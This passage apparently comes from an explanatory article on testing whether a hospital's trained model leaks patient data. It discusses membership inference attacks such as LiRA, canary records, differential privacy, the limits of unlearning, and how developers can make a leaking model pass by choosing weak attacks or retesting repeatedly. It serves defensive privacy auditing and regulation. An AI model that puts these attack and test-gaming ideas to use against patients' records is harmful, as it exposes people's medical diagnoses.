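A pooled result averages the risk across patients. An upper bound of 0.3 per cent could mean that every patient faces a 0.3 per cent risk, or that three in 1,000 face certain exposure and the rest face none. The test cannot distinguish these cases, but European law treats them very differently.

Brännvall and colleagues cite Jälkö and others as showing that pooling can also distort the false positive rate. Suppose an attack wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of records overall. The rate might be 0 per cent for 98 patients in 100 and 5 per cent for the other two, whose records are unusual. A flag on one of those two is much weaker evidence than the overall rate implies. Different attacks, and even repeated runs of the same attack, also flag largely different people, so a patient whom one run misses isn't necessarily safe.

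To learn about the risk to one patient, the hospital has to repeat the attack on his record across many models. If it trains 256 models on random halves of its patients, about 128 of them will include his record. If the attack fails on all 128, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its success rate against him is about 2.3 per cent. Lowering that to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 models that include him. These figures describe the training procedure, not the single published model that an attacker will work on.

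Testing with canaries, which are invented records planted in the training data, takes less work. Suppose the hospital plants letters about 300 invented patients, all with rare diseases and odd histories, and a validated attack without false alarms finds none of them. The upper bound on the chance that the attack finds an invented patient is then about 1 per cent. If the man is no more exposed than they are, the bound applies to him too. The argument therefore depends on whether the invented patients are unusual enough. Their letters would also make up nearly 6 per cent of the training data and might make the model slightly worse.

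### Attacks that nobody has invented yet

A test measures how well a model resists the attacks known at the time. A hospital that tested its model and published the weights in 2020 could not have recalled them when LiRA, a much stronger attack, appeared a year later. The man's diagnosis will stay sensitive for the rest of his life, and because Fabry disease is inherited, it may still matter to his relatives after his death.

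The law partly accounts for this. The EDPB tells authorities to consider technological developments as well as current technology, and its draft guidelines refer to developments that are reasonably foreseeable. Brännvall and colleagues read this as excluding an attack that nobody could have foreseen, although they accept that another reading is possible. If such an attack arrives, the weights become personal data again, and everyone who holds a copy may then have duties to patients they don't know.

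The EDPB calls it good practice to reassess anonymised data periodically. If the hospital finds that the published weights are no longer anonymous, it can only issue a warning, so it has to allow for better attacks before publishing.

A hospital can test its model against a stronger attacker than it expects. The tester might receive every patient's record except the target's, and enough computing power to train hundreds of reference models. If a near-optimal attack fails even then, attackers who know less should fail too. But a successful attack under these conditions may exaggerate the real danger, and the hospital might hold back a model that is safe in practice.

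This margin covers attackers with more knowledge or money, but it may not cover a better method. Even LiRA only approximates the best possible membership test. Testers don't know how much they are missing, and researchers may later develop a closer approximation.

Differential privacy avoids this problem because its limit also holds for future attacks, but the limit is only reassuring if ε is small. With a large ε, the hospital would have to rely on tests to argue that the real leakage is lower than the limit, and those tests can become outdated.

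Adding noise during training can reduce leakage even when the privacy proof gives no useful guarantee. Aerni and colleagues trained a classifier with so little noise that ε exceeded 100 million, which guarantees nothing. All the unproven defences with similar accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times as much on the canaries. The hospital therefore has good reason to train with some noise, even if it can't add enough for a strong guarantee.

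### Why unlearning cannot repair a release

If the man asks the hospital to erase his data after publication, the hospital could try unlearning, which removes one person's influence from a trained model. Exact unlearning retrains at least part of the model without his records. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights to make the model behave as if it had never been trained on them. This takes less computation but requires another test to show that it worked.

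That test has the same weaknesses as the first one. Brännvall and colleagues cite work by Hayes and others, who found that the usual checks overstate how well approximate unlearning protects people, because those checks use the same attack on every record. An attack tailored to the man's record does considerably better.

Unlearning can also put other patients' privacy at risk. Carlini and others removed the most exposed tenth of the records from a dataset and trained new models on the rest. Some previously safe records then became exposed, apparently because they were now the unusual ones. The researchers call this the onion effect. Hayes and others found that leakage increased for more than half of the remaining records under two recent methods of approximate unlearning.

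Even perfect unlearning changes only the hospital's own copy, and anyone who kept the published file can compare it with the corrected one. The alternative is to protect people during training. Brännvall and others used a membership attack to find the most exposed records, gave those records less weight in training and added noise. On one benchmark, this clearly reduced the attack's success without a significant loss of accuracy, and the risk did not visibly move to other records.

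### Who should run the test

The hospital knows its data best, but it also wants to publish. A developer who chooses the tests can make a model look safe by leaving out the attacks that would succeed. Brännvall and colleagues recommend that the test be independent of the release decision, as banks separate the people who validate a risk model from those who build it.

Repeated testing can also let a leaking model pass. Suppose a test catches a leak 95 per cent of the time. If the hospital retrains the model 20 times without fixing the leak, the probability that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent. The hospital should therefore choose the attacks and the pass mark before testing begins, and report the results of every round.

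A regulator could help set these terms. Under the EU's AI Act, authorities run regulatory sandboxes, where they supervise the development and testing of new systems under an agreed plan. The plan could include the test protocol, and the authority could require a minimum set of attacks. That would limit the developer's conflict of interest, though the authority would then share responsibility if those attacks missed something. Brännvall and colleagues know of no body that checks privacy tests or maintains a shared collection of models with known leaks.

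An authority could handle doubtful results the way banking supervisors do. They check a bank's market-risk model by counting how often it failed in 250 observations. No single cut-off reliably separates good models from bad ones, so they divide the possible counts into three zones and ask the bank for more information when the count falls in the middle one. Among the hospital's 1,000 patients, three flags would be a reason to look at those three patients, though they would not prove a leak.

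Whoever runs the test needs the training records, so the hospital has to arrange it before deleting them.

### What the report should contain

Someone who reads a test report years later may be unable to repeat the test, because the data no longer exist. Brännvall and colleagues therefore propose more detail than the EDPB's 2024 opinion asks for. The hospital's report would cover:

- what it plans to release, to whom, and what the test assumed an attacker would know and could afford;
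- who ran the test, when, and whether they had any say in the release;
- the attacks, measures and pass marks fixed in advance, and how the tester chose the patients and the comparison group;
- how the tester validated each attack, including its detection limit, known biases and the lowest false positive rate that the comparison group was large enough to measure;
- the results with their uncertainty, for the most exposed patients as well as overall, and the results of simpler and stronger attacks for comparison;
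- how sure an attacker would be after a flag, for several starting beliefs;
- any differential privacy guarantee, with ε, δ and the unit that it protects;
- earlier rounds of testing, including failures, and what the hospital changed after each;
- the events that should trigger a new assessment, such as a stronger published attack.

The hospital should compare the upper bound, not the estimate, with its pass mark. For the health service that extracted nothing from 1,000 patients, the estimate is zero but the upper bound is 30,000 people.
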